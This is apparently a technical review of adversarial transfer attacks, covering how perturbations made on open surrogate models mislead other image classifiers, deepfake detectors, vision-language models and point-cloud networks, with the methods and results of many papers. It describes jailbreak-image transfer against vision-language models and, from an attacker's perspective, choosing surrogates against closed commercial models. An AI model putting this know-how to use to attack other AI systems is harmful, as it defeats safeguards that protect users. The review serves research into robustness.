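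There is less evidence that the theory explains transfer. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to make a set of mislabelled images, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled most often. This fits the theory, but five architectures is a small sample, and one that resembles ResNet-50 for some other reason might both learn more from the images and be misled more often.

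The fragile-feature account does not easily explain how attacks transfer between adversarially trained models. Adversarial training uses adversarial inputs with their correct labels to teach a model not to rely on features that a small change can flip. If models shared only fragile features, attacks should transfer poorly between models trained this way. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that transfer was weak between ordinary classifiers and stronger between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that adversarially trained models all concentrate on the same meaningful parts of an object, so a perturbation that damages those parts for one model damages them for the others.

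The two papers' results conflict for victim models without adversarial training. The 2026 paper found weak transfer unless both the surrogate and the victim had adversarial training, while the 2025 paper reports that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates work against diverse targets. Under either result, shared features seem to matter for transfer, whether or not they are fragile.

For an attack to transfer, the two models may also need to arrange their features similarly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, so raising one feature partly raises or lowers others.

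A model with only two dimensions might store "chair" as (1, 0), "vase" as (0, 1) and "stripes" as (0.5, 0.87). Adding one unit of stripes raises the vase score by 0.87 and the chair score by 0.5, so "vase" gains 0.37 on "chair", although stripes have nothing to do with either shape. If another model stores the two shapes the same way but stripes as (0.87, 0.5), "chair" gains 0.37 on "vase" instead, and an attack that uses stripes to push the first model towards "vase" pushes the second towards "chair".

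In small synthetic networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that gradient attacks closely matched the perturbations this geometry predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different models converged. Because they controlled both the compression and the correlations in the data, their results come closer to showing cause than a comparison of ready-made models could. That control required a less realistic setup, since the main synthetic model is a two-layer linear network.

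### Shared encoders and shared data

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much different kinds of similarity between full-sized image classifiers affect transfer. They trained 60 detectors of faked faces, one for every combination of six backbones (the main network architecture), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then created adversarial images against each detector, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and tested them on the other 59.

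The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard set of methods, and CW-EOT, which optimises the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. The table shows how much sharing a property added to the transfer success rate, in percentage points, with the other relevant properties held fixed.

| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
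| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Every kind of similarity helped transfer, but the ranking depends on the attack, so no single property of two models determines how well attacks will transfer between them. The pretraining result is the most relevant to commercial models, because many vision-language systems start from a pretrained image encoder. Pretraining on the same task was enough to improve transfer, even though most pairs in that comparison had different backbones and so could not have shared pretrained weights.

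Another theory is that attacks transfer because models have the same gaps in their training data. If neither model was trained on views of chairs from below, nothing in training determines how either should label one, and both may mislabel it the same way. Mamede and colleagues cannot separate this explanation from shared features, since detectors trained on the same images have the same examples to learn from and the same gaps. Overlapping data was also not enough for reliable transfer. The broadest training set contained all the edited-face images, yet CW-EOT transferred between detectors trained on that set and detectors trained on edited faces alone only 13 to 14% of the time. For the other three types of fake, the rate was 24 to 34%.

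### Overfitting to the surrogate

A white-box attack exploits the weaknesses of one model, whether or not other models share them. Both attacks on the deepfake detectors succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were built for, but across all the other detectors, AutoAttack's success rate averaged 7.21% and CW-EOT's 19.52%. The perturbations had overfitted to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

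Attacking several surrogates at once is one remedy, and the linear example shows why it can work. Suppose each surrogate's weight vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the victim's, and whatever is left over is peculiar to that surrogate and at right angles to everything else. If the attacker averages $n$ surrogates, the shared part stays the same while the peculiar parts partly cancel, and the cosine becomes

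$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.09 + 0.91/n}}.$$

This is 0.3 with one surrogate and 0.53 with four. The higher value is just enough to flip the victim with the margin of 0.5, which no single surrogate could do at the same budget.

Averaging does not remove quirks that all the surrogates share and the victim lacks, so ten variants of one encoder may be less useful than three unrelated encoders. If each surrogate also has a component of 0.6 along such a shared direction, the cosine cannot exceed $0.3/\sqrt{0.09 + 0.36} = 0.45$, however many surrogates the attacker adds.

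Varying the input works on a similar principle. If the attacker slightly rotates, shifts or rescales the picture before each gradient step, a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions stops helping, and the search has to find one that works across all versions. CW-EOT does this with ten random versions per step, and it transferred better than AutoAttack. The random changes may not fully explain that result, because CW-EOT also uses a different loss and continues until the wrong answer leads by a set margin.

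Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more heavily regularised surrogates (whose training discourages extreme weights) transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. When they retrained a complex surrogate on a fresh sample, its loss at a given input varied more than a simpler one's, so a perturbation tuned to one version was more likely to exploit a quirk specific to that version. It is uncertain whether this holds for encoders with hundreds of millions of weights.

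Also, a victim model can be vulnerable even when the average success rate is low. Mamede and colleagues excluded surrogates that had the victim's backbone or its complete set of fake training images, then counted an image as a success if any version of it misled the victim. The mean success rate was 64.48%. This is an upper bound for that pool of versions, not the rate to expect from a single input, because the attacker would have 60 or 80 versions of each image to choose from and would need the victim's answers to know which one worked.

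### Comparing models layer by layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Someone runs the inputs through both models, takes the features at one layer of each, subtracts the averages, and stores the results in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The two layers may have different numbers of features, and rotating or rescaling either set makes no difference.

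If one layer gives a red chair, a blue chair, a red vase and a blue vase the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and another gives them −3, −3, 3 and 3, both layers separate the chairs from the vases in the same way, so their CKA is 1. A third layer that gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 separates the objects by colour, and its CKA with each of the other two is 0.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similarly different models represent 1,000 captioned photographs. They compared the last five layers of two surrogates, both versions of CLIP, with the last five layers of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Similarity did not peak at the final layers. With the larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5, for example, some pairs of earlier layers were more alike than the final pair. Most earlier attacks of this type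 optimise only the surrogate's final features, and Nie and colleagues argue that this ties the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Their own attack uses a block of late layers, and they report an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models.

This correlation is suggestive but doesn't establish cause. CKA measures how similarly models arrange ordinary photographs, but an adversarial perturbation may push an image in a direction in which ordinary photographs hardly vary. Two layers could therefore agree on every clean image and still respond differently to the perturbation. The sample is also small, and neither victim is a commercial model. The success of the complete attack doesn't show that layer similarity is the cause, because the attack also adds random dropout (switching off parts of the surrogate at random) and a penalty for perturbations that work unevenly across surrogates.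 To test for cause, an experimenter would have to change only the layers, choosing some with high and some with low similarity to the victim, and check whether the attack succeeds more often with the more similar layers.

### When image attacks fail to transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) provides the main contrary evidence. The researchers used gradients to optimise jailbreak images, which get a model to produce harmful material it should withhold, and tested them across more than 40 open vision-language models. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other. Transfer was no better when the target model shared an image encoder or a language model with the original, or when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once.

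Schaeffer and colleagues got partial transfer only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and the victim had only seen extra training data, an image made against the other model raised the victim's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. When two models started identically but went through a different number of training stages, the attack did not transfer. An image made against eight models closely related to the victim, all attacked together, brought the victim's score near its ceiling, except when the victim was the one trained in two stages. The researchers say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and they do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

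In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why some attacks fail to transfer. They distinguish attacks on the input data, which all models share, from attacks on a model's internal representation, which is private to it. Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal features are rotated relative to each other. An altered input harms both networks equally, but a perturbation made for one network's features has, on average, no effect when added to the other's. The fraction of the harm that carries over is the cosine between the first network's output weights and a randomly rotated copy of them, which averages zero.

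Their experiments mostly follow the theory. Attacks on the internal inputs of language models failed between independently built models but worked between fine-tuned versions of the same model. CKA reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs, so a high score did not guarantee that an attack would transfer. Direct cosine similarity separated the cases better. It was below 0.05 for independent models and above 0.9 for fine-tuned ones. That makes sense because CKA ignores rotations, and a rotation is what defeats an attack on internal features.

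This is harder to apply to pictures, because pixels are also data that every vision-language model receives. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture affects the language model like a disturbance of its internal features, because a connector trained separately for each model translates the image first. They found that no two of the models they compared had similar features just after the connector. Perturbations inserted after that point and optimised against the language model alone did transfer, which supports the view that the connector prevents image attacks from transferring. But the argument cannot apply to all image attacks, because Nie and colleagues' attack does transfer.

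Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide transfer into two steps, either of which can fail. A perturbation built on an open encoder must change what the victim's encoder produces, and that change must then persist through the connector and the language model and alter the answer. To see how often models rely on the same evidence, they compared the 20% of image patches that were most important to each model. For LLaVA and two CLIP encoders, the overlap (shared patches divided by all patches in either model's top 20%) was 0.11, about the same as for two random selections. Importance maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this result gives little reason to expect a perturbation concentrated on one model's most important patches to also fall on another's.

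The attacks that failed and those that succeeded had different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests, and they optimised it through the entire surrogate, including the connector. Nie and colleagues wanted the victim model to describe the wrong scene, and they optimised each image on encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Any competent image encoder can represent a wrong scene and pass it on, whereas an instruction to misbehave may exist only as a quirk of one connector and language model. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in their victims, budgets and scoring, so it needs a direct test with the same models and both goals.

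### What changes with point clouds

If that reading is right, an attack on the encoder's raw output seems more likely to transfer than either of Liu and Cheung's attacks. Their caption attack and vision attack both go through the connector, and Gupta and colleagues found little similarity between image models after the connector.

The encoders themselves are a bigger obstacle to transfer in 3D than in images. Image encoders differ, but they all take a fixed grid of pixels, and vision transformers divide it into patches at fixed positions. Point networks differ even in how they define a neighbourhood. PointNet, an early classifier, processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across the cloud. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes those links at every layer. Point-BERT groups points around sampled centres.

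These differences limit how well gradients can align. PointNet's main branch keeps only the maximum of each of its 1,024 features across the points, so at most 1,024 points in a cloud of 8,192 receive any gradient through it. If the victim's gradient is spread evenly over all 8,192 points, the cosine between the two gradients cannot exceed $\sqrt{1024/8192} = 0.35$, even if they agree perfectly on the points they share. That would not flip the victim in the linear example. The limit applies to a single step; over many steps the attacker can reach more points, because different points come to hold the maximum. Transfer rates vary widely between pairs of point networks.

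Resampling a point cloud may remove the points the attacker moved, a problem that largely doesn't arise with images because resizing keeps the whole scene. If an attacker displaces 80 points out of 8,192 and the victim's software keeps a random 1,024, only about ten of the 80 will remain. Farthest point sampling could have the opposite effect, because it favours isolated points and so tends to keep moved points that stand apart from the rest. The same cloud could therefore fail against one service and succeed against another with an identical network. Bending a whole region of the surface is safer, since any sample of the cloud will show the bend, but smoothing made Liu and Cheung's targeted attacks less successful.

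Shared training favours transfer from point clouds to pictures. Through ULIP-2, PointLLM's encoder shares some of its training signal with image encoders, and shared pretraining helped attacks transfer among the deepfake detectors. However, that training used undistorted objects, and matching features on those objects does not guarantee matching gradients. As a first check, researchers could use open models to distort a chair against PointLLM's encoder until its features resemble a vase's, render the result, and measure whether CLIP's features for the picture have also moved towards "vase".

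## How well do attacks transfer between point-cloud networks?

Researchers usually test point-cloud transfer on classifiers, which give each point cloud one label from a fixed list, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine attack methods on classifiers. Point clouds that 3D-Adv, an early attack, created using PointNet misled three other classifiers only 1.3 to 4.9% of the time. CoSA, the paper's own method, misled the same three 48.8 to 62.7% of the time, but it distorted the objects much more.

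### An objective with a hard limit

In a transfer attack on a classifier, the attacker looks for point shifts $\delta$ that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{mis}(f_s, P+\delta, y) + \lambda\, L_{per}(P, P+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P, P+\delta) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ is the clean cloud, $y$ is its true label and $f_s$ is the surrogate. The attack is untargeted. Its two terms serve the same purposes as those in Liu and Cheung's objective for PointLLM, but that objective had no limit $\varepsilon$.

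*AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) argues for a hard limit on the distance $D$ because it lets researchers compare attacks at the same budget. $D$ is usually the largest change to any coordinate, which makes the limit simple to enforce. If a gradient step moves a coordinate 0.21 from its original value and the budget is 0.18, the attacker reduces the change to 0.18.

Tang and colleagues use large budgets, 0.18 and 0.45. Point clouds are commonly scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. At that scale, 0.18 is 9% of the ball's width and 0.45 is 22.5%.

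Many attacks also build a margin into the misclassification loss, as Lou and colleagues do. For a wrong label $t'$, Hamdi and colleagues use

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t'} F_i - F_{t'} + \kappa,\; 0\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is the surrogate's raw score for label $i$. Suppose "vase" scores 12, "chair" scores 10 and $\kappa$ is 30. The surrogate already answers "vase", but the loss is still 28, so the search continues until "vase" leads by 30.

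### Varying the input

Image attacks transferred better when the image was changed slightly before each gradient step, and a similar approach has a large effect on point clouds. In *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu and Hu (2021) train a small network to shift, rotate and shear the adversarial cloud so that it is classified correctly again. The attacker then adjusts the points until the surrogate misclassifies both the transformed and untransformed clouds. These two steps alternate for ten rounds, and the final attack optimises the cloud through the trained network.

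Without any transformation, adversarial clouds built on PointNet misled DGCNN 4.43% of the time. Random transformations of the whole cloud raised this to 20.04%, random transformations of individual points to 26.76%, and the learned transformation to 42.19%. The learned transformation also raised 3D-Adv's rate from 1.28% to 35.75%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the transformation, whichever attack it is combined with.

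Liu and Hu let each point move by at most 0.02, and only at right angles to the surface, which is a much tighter limit than 0.18. Their success rates are still hard to compare with those of Tang and colleagues. Liu and Hu tested 250 objects that the classifiers recognised well. Their attacks were targeted, but they define success as fooling the model, which may include any wrong label.

### Splitting the perturbation

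Tang and colleagues describe PF-Attack, a 2023 method, as randomly dividing the perturbation into several smaller ones during the search, presumably to avoid a perturbation that works only as a whole. If each part alone pushes the surrogate model towards a wrong label, the perturbation may still mislead a victim model that is insensitive to some of the parts.

### Changing the representation

Other methods look for the perturbation in a different description of the shape. AdvPC, the attack that Hamdi and colleagues developed, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary objects tends to remove stray points when it rebuilds a shape. The attacker minimises

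$$(1-\gamma)\, f\big(F(P+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, f\big(F(G(P+\delta))\big),$$

where $F$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the autoencoder, $f$ is the misclassification loss and $\gamma$ sets the balance. A change that the autoencoder removes does nothing to lower the second term, so the search favours changes that resemble a natural part of the object.

*Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents AOF, an attack that separates an object's overall shape from its fine detail. The attacker links each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer pairs a larger weight, and stores the weights in a matrix $A$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each point's total weight, the eigenvectors of $L = D - A$ are patterns over the points, ordered from smooth to jagged. The first $m$ patterns describe the overall shape.

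In a graph of three points in a row, linked with weights of 1, the two smoothest patterns are a uniform shift and a tilt. If the middle point is raised by 0.3, keeping only these two patterns leaves a rise of 0.1 at every point. The remainder, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, is fine detail.

AOF optimises only the smooth part of the perturbation and tries to make the surrogate misclassify both the full cloud and a smoothed version. Liu and colleagues justify this by showing that classifiers can recognise objects from their smooth part alone. When that part was built from 100 patterns, PointNet's accuracy on the training objects fell only from 99.84% to 96.54%. DGCNN's fell from 100% to 88.51%, and to 76.34% with 50 patterns. Both networks rely mostly on overall shape, but DGCNN seems to depend more on detail.

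### Critical feature guidance

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* that different classifiers seem to rely on the same parts of an object. The 200 points that mattered most to each network's answer clustered in similar places, such as an aeroplane's nose, wings and tail. Their method, CFG, therefore aims to damage the features that correspond to those parts.

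The attacker takes the surrogate's features at an intermediate layer and uses the gradient to measure how much each one contributes to the classification. These gradients become weights $G_i$, and the attack adds the term

$$\sum_i G_i\, A_i(x^{adv})$$

to the loss, where $A_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ for the altered cloud. Suppose two features both have strength 2, one responding to a chair's back with weight 0.9 and the other to an incidental pattern with weight 0.1. Halving the first lowers the term by 0.9, while halving the second lowers it by only 0.1, so the search has more reason to damage the chair's back.

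This term accounts for nearly all of CFG's transfer. With a budget of 0.18 and PointNet as the surrogate, the attack misled DGCNN 2.4% of the time without the term and 39.3% with it. The choice of layer also matters, and with DGCNN as the surrogate, the second of four convolutional layers worked best. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first layer has not yet learned the important features and that the later ones are too specific to the surrogate. Nie and colleagues argued much the same about the final layers of image encoders.

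The evidence for shared features is weaker than the evidence for improved transfer. Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, compared the gradients of several point networks and found that they vary significantly between architectures. The networks could still share features, because two of them may rely on the same part of an object, such as a wing, but react to different movements of its points. When Tang and colleagues used PointMamba as the surrogate, CFG also misled the other three networks only 10.4 to 12.5% of the time on ModelNet40 at the smaller budget, no better than AOF on any of them.

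Pang and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 53.1% across four classical models at that budget. Two of the four are versions of PointNet++, and attacks transfer easily between them. Excluding transfers between those two versions, in both directions, lowers the average to 48.0%. Between PointNet and DGCNN, the average over both directions is 34.3%.

### How CoSA uses prototypes

CoSA also works through an autoencoder, but it describes each object as a blend of typical examples of its class.

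The autoencoder turns a cloud into a code of 384 numbers. For each class, Tang and colleagues group the codes of its objects into five clusters and take the centre of each as a prototype. A chair's code $z$ is then approximated by a mixture of the five chair prototypes, which form the columns of $D_y$:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \|z - D_y\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda_{spa}\|\alpha\|_1.$$

The second term encourages a mixture of few prototypes. A particular chair might come out as 0.7 of one prototype and 0.3 of another.

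The attacker keeps these proportions fixed and alters the prototypes:

$$z' = (D_y + U\Gamma)\,\alpha^*.$$

The three columns of $U$ are directions in the space of codes, and $\Gamma$ sets how far each prototype moves along them. The decoder turns $z'$ back into a point cloud, and the attacker clips the result to the budget. The search runs for 2,000 steps, with a penalty equal to the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance.

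Restricting the changes to three directions is meant to filter out movements that affect only the surrogate. But the attacker also chooses $U$, and because $\alpha^*$ is fixed, $\Gamma\alpha^*$ is only three numbers. For a single object, the attacker can therefore produce any change to the 384 numbers by pointing one column of $U$ in the desired direction and scaling $\Gamma$ to match. The three directions do tie the prototypes' movements together, and the penalties influence which solution the search finds. The restriction would limit the final code much more if the attacker had to use the same $U$ for many objects.

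### Transfer rates and their cost in distortion

Tang and colleagues tested CoSA on ModelNet40, a set of clean computer-made objects, and on ScanObjectNN, whose 2,882 test objects are real scans with noise, missing parts and background clutter. Each cloud had 1,024 points. The four classifiers were PointNet, DGCNN, a transformer called PCT, and PointMamba, which processes the points as a sequence.

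The table gives transfer rates from PointNet on ModelNet40 at a budget of 0.18, along with the average distortion that Tang and colleagues report for each attack.

| Attack | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) | PointMamba (%) | Chamfer (× 10⁻³) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.041 | 0.609 |
| KNN | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 0.461 | 2.132 |
| AdvPC | 22.4 | 16.3 | 29.0 | 0.889 | 0.710 |
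| AOF | 29.4 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 1.661 | 1.251 |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 | 23.4 | 38.2 | 2.529 | 2.004 |
| CFG | 39.3 | 30.4 | 50.8 | 3.561 | 2.611 |
| CoSA | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 | 1.749 | 1.074 |

These rates probably exclude objects that the victim model misclassifies even without an attack. Liu and colleagues put the usual accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects at around 90%, so if those errors counted, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%, and 3D-Adv scores well below that.

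CoSA's Chamfer distance is about 43 times 3D-Adv's. How visible CoSA's changes are depends on the distance formula, which Tang and colleagues do not give. If they averaged unsquared distances, CoSA's value of 1.749 × 10⁻³ means an average shift of about 0.002. If they squared the distances first, the typical shift is closer to 0.03 or 0.04.

The autoencoder probably accounts for some of this distortion. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues found that compressing and rebuilding a cloud produced a Chamfer distance of 0.66 × 10⁻³, over a third of CoSA's total. If both figures use the same formula, rebuilding the cloud distorts it about 16 times as much as the whole 3D-Adv attack.

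Giving attacks the same budget doesn't make them equally visible. Raising CoSA's budget from 0.18 to 0.45 added only 3 to 5 percentage points to its transfer rates from PointNet, so the distortion penalty seems to limit the changes to most clouds before the budget does. 3D-Adv stops at a much smaller distortion than CoSA, which may explain some of the gap between their transfer rates. Tang and colleagues found that transfer gradually fell as they strengthened CoSA's distortion penalty.

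Larger distortions cannot explain CoSA's lead over CFG, because CFG distorts the objects about twice as much by Chamfer distance and transfers less often. Another weakness of the comparison is that Tang and colleagues may have copied the CFG rates on DGCNN and PCT from Pang and colleagues instead of rerunning the attack on their own test set. The rates in the two papers match to the decimal, and those from Pang and colleagues came from a subset of 250 objects. With 250 objects, a rate of 39.3% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so sampling error alone is unlikely to have produced CoSA's 15.8-point lead on DGCNN, but a difference in the choice of objects could account for part of it.

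On ScanObjectNN, CoSA's success rates from PointNet rose to between 63.6 and 73.6%. The rates for KNN, a simpler attack that penalises points that move away from their neighbours, rose much further, from about 6% on ModelNet40 to between 45.2 and 54.4%. CoSA's lead over KNN therefore shrank from 42–57 percentage points to 17–19. Pang and colleagues saw a similar rise and attributed it to victim networks being weaker on real scans. Tang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a random shift of the same size, which would have shown how much of the success came from the attacks themselves.

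### Why the prototypes seem to matter most

To find out which part of CoSA helps, Tang and colleagues removed the prototypes and the three-direction restriction separately. These are the transfer rates in per cent from PointNet on ModelNet40, again at a budget of 0.18.

| Prototypes | Three directions | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 27.4 | 18.5 | 23.6 |
| No | Yes | 32.2 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
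| Yes | No | 52.3 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 |

Adding the prototypes alone gives about nine tenths of the total improvement. Adding the three directions afterwards contributes only about 3 points. This fits the algebra, since the directions barely limit what the attacker can do to a single object.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the prototypes steer the attack towards changes that matter to every network. Some of the gain could also come from the decoder. Once the attacker describes a chair as a mixture of prototypes, the decoder builds a blend of typical chairs, which may differ from the original even before the attack changes anything. If the victim network misidentifies some of these blends, those failures count as successful attacks. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because a blend of typical chairs should be easy to recognise. Testing the victims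 on unattacked blends would settle the question, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

### Transfer is not symmetric

An attack may transfer well from one network to another but poorly in the opposite direction. These are CoSA's rates, in per cent, for every pair of networks on ModelNet40 at the smaller budget.

| Surrogate | PointNet as victim | DGCNN as victim | PCT as victim | PointMamba as victim |
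|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 |
| DGCNN | 39.7 | – | 45.7 | 73.4 |
| PCT | 35.5 | 58.6 | – | 74.3 |
| PointMamba | 39.1 | 45.5 | 33.2 | – |

Adversarial point clouds built on PCT misled PointMamba 74.3% of the time, but those built on PointMamba misled PCT only 33.2% of the time. On average across all pairs, attacks succeeded most often against PointMamba (70.1%) and least often when built on it (39.3%).

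Differences in the victims' sensitivity can produce this gap, and some surrogates may also have more weaknesses of their own for the search to exploit. Gradient alignment alone cannot produce it, because the angle between two models' gradients at the same point is the same whichever model is the surrogate.

The direction in which attacks transfer better between two networks can depend on the attack method. CoSA transferred better from PointNet to DGCNN (55.1%) than from DGCNN to PointNet (39.7%). Liu and Hu's learned transformations showed the reverse, with 42.19% from PointNet to DGCNN and 67.06% from DGCNN to PointNet. An attacker choosing a surrogate for a closed model therefore cannot rely on a ranking of surrogates made with a different method.

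### Generating a new shape

Dai and Xiao keep 200 points of a shape and use a diffusion model to generate the rest, rather than altering a finished object. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, here over 1,000 steps, until a plausible object remains. During the last 200 steps, the attacker also moves the points that most affect the surrogate's answer, to make a wrong label more likely.

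The tests used aeroplanes, chairs and cars from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models. With PointNet as the surrogate and a nominal budget of 0.16, AdvPC transferred 0.5% of the time on average, PF-Attack 6.2% and the diffusion attack 36.6%. A stronger version of the diffusion attack, with three surrogates and random subsampling, reached 90.1% on the five classifiers not used as surrogates.

Random subsampling averages the gradient over several copies of the cloud, each missing a random half of the generated points. On chairs, subsampling alone improved transfer more than extra surrogates did. The basic attack averaged 21.9% across the five classifiers never used as surrogates. Subsampling with a single surrogate raised this to 78.1%, three surrogates without subsampling raised it to 65.2%, and the two together raised it to 85.2%. For point clouds, an attacker with only one good surrogate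 may therefore be able to compensate by varying the input.

These rates are not comparable to CoSA's. Dai and Xiao generate 20 versions of each shape and keep only those that mislead the surrogates, which removes many likely failures before the transfer test. The budget of 0.16 limits the adversarial changes made during generation, but the finished shape can be completely different from any original object. The test also treats a shape completed from part of a chair as a chair. If it looks more like a stool, a classifier that labels it a stool is arguably correct.

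The results also depend on which objects are attacked. Among their baselines, AdvPC averaged 0.5% on the three categories but 7.0% on the whole ShapeNet test set. In a separate test with a simple gradient attack, the five most common classes made up half of the data but only 14% of the successful attacks. Networks seem harder to attack on objects that are common in their training data, so a test limited to rare classes could make an attack look much stronger than it would be on everyday objects.

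### From classifiers to language models

The papers that introduce CoSA and CFG report results only on small, open classifiers, and none on models that produce language.

The classifiers within each benchmark also share the same labels and training objects (9,843 objects in ModelNet40). This probably helps attacks transfer, as shared training data did among the deepfake detectors. CoSA relies on the labels more directly because it needs enough examples of each class to build its prototypes. An attacker facing a commercial model would have to guess which classes and examples are relevant.

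A fixed list also makes some mistakes easier to cause. A classifier that calls a desk a table is wrong, even if the shape is close to the boundary between them. PointLLM could answer "a wooden desk or table", and an LLM judge might accept that. But PointLLM names only about half of the clean ModelNet40 objects correctly, so many of its correct answers may be easy to overturn. Only a test can show which effect is larger.

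PointLLM would be a reasonable model to start with, but existing adversarial clouds don't match its input format. The classifiers take 1,024 points without colour, and PointLLM takes 8,192 with colour. Adding the missing points afterwards could weaken the attack, so rebuilding it with an autoencoder and surrogates that handle 8,192 points would be safer. CoSA's autoencoder comes from a family of networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of a cloud, as PointLLM's encoder, Point-BERT, does. That similarity might help the attack transfer.

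Commercial models that accept only pictures add another obstacle, because the points usually have to be turned into a surface before rendering. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the success rates of two earlier attacks fell from 100% to under 10% in most cases after the clouds were rebuilt as surfaces and resampled, even before any transfer to a second model. CoSA might lose less because its clouds have fewer isolated points that reconstruction would turn into spikes, but Tang and colleagues leave physical-world attacks to later research.

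## Do misleading poses found on open models also mislead commercial ones?

An attacker may be able to fool a model that sees only pictures by turning an object rather than altering its shape. The fullest test of this idea on a commercial model is *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), in which Ruan, Liu and colleagues searched for misleading poses on an open CLIP encoder and showed the resulting pictures to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 75.4% to 50.3%. But random poses alone lowered it to 56.3%, so most of the drop did not depend on the search.

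### Earlier viewpoint attacks

Researchers were attacking image classifiers by changing the viewpoint well before AdvDreamer. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) traces the idea to Alcorn and colleagues, who used a differentiable renderer, a program that lets gradients pass from the image back to the object's pose. That approach needs a finished 3D model of the object.

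ViewFool instead uses photographs of an object to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that predicts what a camera would see from any position, and then searches for a distribution of misleading viewpoints. An extra term keeps the distribution spread out, so the attack doesn't depend on one exact camera angle. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduce GMVFool, which uses a mixture of several distributions and can cover separate groups of misleading viewpoints, such as views from behind and from above. Both methods need many photographs of the same object, while AdvDreamer needs only one.

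### How AdvDreamer builds a picture

A segmentation model cuts the main object out of the photograph, and a diffusion model fills the hole in the background. A reconstruction model such as TripoSR then builds a 3D version of the object from that single view. The attacker sets three rotation angles, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a scale. The software renders the object with those settings, and another diffusion model puts it back into the scene, adding shadows and hiding any parts that should be behind something else.

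According to the supplement to the conference version, *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), the search can vary the scale from 0.5 to 1.5. One angle can take any value, while the other two can change by only 20° and 10° either way. If the angles are listed in the main paper's order of yaw, pitch and roll, the object can face in any direction but stays nearly upright.

### What the search optimises

To score a picture $X'$, the attacker compares its CLIP features with those of the phrase "a photo of a …" for each label in a list. The cosine similarities $s_i$ become probabilities, and the loss is high when the true label $y_t$ has a low probability:

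$$p(y_i \mid X') = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{ISP} = -\log p(y_t \mid X').$$

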